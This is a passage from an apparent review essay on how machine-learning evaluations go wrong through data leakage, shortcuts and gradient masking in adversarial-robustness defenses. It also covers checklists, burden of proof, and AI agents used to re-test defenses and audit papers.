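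ME-Net, a defense that randomly masks parts of an image and then reconstructs it, had a similar problem. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, and the combination kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attack. Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network a little over 40%, so ME-Net seemed to help. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the attack's gradients over 40 random masks, and accuracy fell to 32%, below the baseline. As with the civil war models, the artifact inflated the new method's score more than the old one's, so comparing them didn't cancel it out.

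### Suspicion of good results

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest finding out how predictable an outcome is and distrusting any score higher than that predictability allows. For robustness, some limits are certain. If an attacker may change each pixel by half of its full range, the attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no defense can then do better than guessing.

A strange pattern in the results can be more informative than a high score. Hu and colleagues tested a detector of adversarial examples using PGD with two different losses. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and more than 32% with the other, although the success rates usually differ by a few points at most. This led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code, where they found that the attack used the gradient itself instead of its sign. When the classifier was confident, the gradient was often $10^{-5}$ or smaller,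 so the attack hardly changed the image. A new attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

Investigating only the results that look too good works poorly against shortcuts. A cue that raises a score from 70% to 76% surprises nobody, so researchers with this habit will miss artifacts in the results they expected.

### Two disclosure tools

A researcher's answers to the 21 questions in Kapoor and Narayanan's *model info sheet* should make three arguments: that the test data never interacted with the training data, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the scientific claim is about. Most papers that use machine learning for science make none of these arguments, though some partly address the first by reporting results on held-out data. Making the third argument can reveal some shortcuts, since a researcher who tested at one hospital would have to justify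 a claim about others, but she can't report a cue she doesn't know about.

The sheets would have exposed the errors in the civil war papers, but Kapoor and Narayanan already knew about those errors, so this doesn't show what researchers unaware of their own mistakes would have written on them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a wrong answer could falsely reassure a reviewer, and that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data.

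The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include a three-part checklist. The first part covers flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, such as lacking a precise threat model or an adaptive attack. The second covers common pitfalls, such as never trying a gradient-free attack. The third has checks for special cases, such as trying a new attack on a model built to be insecure. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that following them blindly will probably do more harm than good. PGD training, one of the strongest defenses they knew of, doesn't satisfy every item.

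A researcher filling in an info sheet can go through the known types of data leakage and explain why each one does not apply to her study. No one can rule out attacks on a defense this way, because there is no complete list of them. She can follow the guidelines and adapt the attack to the defense, but most of her effort will go into finding a good adaptation.

### Thirteen more failures

Tramèr and colleagues showed how much can go wrong in that step. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to illustrate different strategies. The designers of nearly all thirteen had run adaptive attacks, compared with only a third of the designers whose defenses were examined in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The code for every defense was available. The new attacks still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, and twelve of the teams replied and confirmed the results.

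The thirteen defenses aren't a clean test of the 2019 guidelines. At least one came out in 2018, and some of the 2019 papers were probably finished before the guidelines appeared that February. But five were from ICLR 2020, and they failed too.

One of those five was a defense by Yin and colleagues, who, in Tramèr and colleagues' view, "seemed to have done everything right". The defense has a separate detector for each category and accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted category approves. Yin and colleagues' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of every detector except the one for the true category. The attack needed to fool only one detector, so it wasted part of the permitted change to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one category at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, and from 55% to 37% on a second version of the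 defense.

A checklist can get researchers to attempt an adaptive attack, but it can't ensure that the attack is good. Carlini and colleagues warned that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy all their recommendations. Tramèr and colleagues still credit guidelines with improving evaluations. They ask researchers not to use their thirteen new attacks as templates, since copying them would again produce attacks poorly adapted to the defense being tested.

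Reviewers can rarely spot such errors just by reading a paper. Hu and colleagues never defined their version of PGD, so a reader would have assumed the standard one. Zimmermann and colleagues write that there are few ways to spot a flawed robustness test without studying the code. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude the same about the errors in the civil war papers. Arp and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell whether a security paper had leakage because it didn't explain how the researchers had split or normalized the data.

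### The burden of proof

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A critic who finds a mistake in a proof doesn't have to show that the theorem is false, since the mistake alone leaves it unproved. They argue that a defense should likewise count as not robust until a convincing evaluation shows otherwise. Critics now usually have to break the defense, but under this standard they would only have to show that the evaluation's attack was weak, for instance because it missed a planted adversarial example.

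Kapoor and Narayanan also put the burden of proof on the researcher who makes a claim, and they advise treating results from machine learning in science as tentative. But the known record of defenses is much worse than that of accuracy claims. Zimmermann and colleagues say only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defenses have held up. Reviews have found leakage in many fields, but they don't show that most accuracy results are wrong.

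An area's record of flawed results matters because it affects what share of a check's alarms are false. Suppose a check flags 80% of flawed results and 10% of sound ones. If 900 out of 1,000 defenses are flawed, the check flags 720 flawed defenses and 10 sound ones. If 100 out of 1,000 accuracy results are flawed, it flags 80 flawed results and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

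False alarms also tend to do more harm for accuracy claims than for robustness claims. If an attack wrongly fails a check, the researcher can usually tune the attack and rerun it, which gives her better evidence. A false alarm about leakage could lead her to delete a legitimate feature or collect data from another hospital. A false accusation of training on test questions could damage a developer's reputation.

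Presuming failure suits robustness claims better than accuracy claims. For accuracy, it seems more sensible to divide the claim in two. If the train-test split is clean, readers can provisionally accept the score as a measure of performance on data from the same source. They should ask for separate evidence before believing that the model has the intended ability or will do as well on data from other sources.

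### Automated auditing

Independent re-evaluation can expose all three artifacts, but only if the second team changes something. Rerunning the same code on the same data reproduces a leak or a shortcut, and an attack that failed because of gradient masking will fail again. Such work is scarce. Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them. AI agents could greatly reduce the effort it takes.

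*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents re-test defenses. It includes 51 defenses with real research code and 24 that Google researchers rewrote as exercises. An agent succeeds if its attack cuts accuracy to less than half the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, at about 50 cents each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses.

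Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. When gradients existed but didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found a correct fix. In one case, it replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that added up the pixels. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what agents can do now.

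More recent work has automated the search for warning signs. Talluri reports that a screening tool was right 92% of the time when it flagged gradient masking. That figure doesn't include the cases it missed.

Agents that audit code and data can already find real problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One reviewed paper described 1,000 random iterations of cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data into training and test parts. An AI reviewer read the code and found only 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region.

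*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that checked 133 figures and tables from 36 papers. After people approved the findings, the audit led to 20 open issues on ten papers. A second audit recommended closing 15 of those issues. But these agents checked whether results could be reproduced, and a result inflated by leakage can be reproducible.

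The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an agent audit and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and that a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. On 72 student projects, agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests that agents will find a bad data split more easily than a shortcut, since deciding whether a cue is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject. Adding more AI auditors may not help much, because they make similar mistakes, and a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

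A positive control, in which auditors check work with known errors, would show how far to trust an audit that finds none. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in an AI-written paper to test whether AI auditors help people find them. The study first removed errors that would be almost impossible to find in the time available, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that auditors catch subtle ones. Auditors also need access to datasets and trained models. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which examines 188 repositories produced by AI research agents, lists 79 cases in which one of these was unavailable.

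None of these studies had the same agents both attack defenses and look for leaks, and the attack scores come from much older models, so it isn't clear which job agents do better. Their successes are easier to trust when they attack defenses, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the model on it. Checking whether a reported leak is real may require someone who knows the subject.

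### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Leakage | Shortcuts | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test set | Prevents training on test items, but doesn't remove illegitimate features | No help, and outsiders can't look for cues | No help, and hiding the defense weakens the test |
| Fresh data from the same source | Exposes memorized answers | No help, because the cue is still there | No help |
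| Data from another source | Exposes memorized answers and some illegitimate features | Exposes a cue that is missing or reversed there | No help |
| Larger samples and confidence intervals | Reduce or show chance error only | Reduce or show chance error only | Reduce or show chance error only; a longer search may help |
| Fixed standard protocol | Prevents mistakes in splitting, but repeats any flaw in the dataset | Gives every model the same cue | Catches many weak tests, but misses weaknesses specific to a defense |
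| Simple baselines | Help if they lack the legitimate signal | Help if they lack the legitimate signal | Can mislead if the attack is weak |
| Releasing code and weights | Shows how researchers prepared the data | Lets others test the model on other data | Lets others build an adaptive attack |
| Checklists and info sheets | Cover the known types | Cover only cues that the researcher suspects | Prompt an adaptive attack, but can't ensure that it is good |
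| Independent re-evaluation | Works if someone audits the data or uses new data | Works if the new data breaks the cue | Works if someone designs a better attack |
| Suspicion of good results | Catches implausibly high scores | Often fails, because the scores look plausible | Catches impossible scores and odd differences between attacks |
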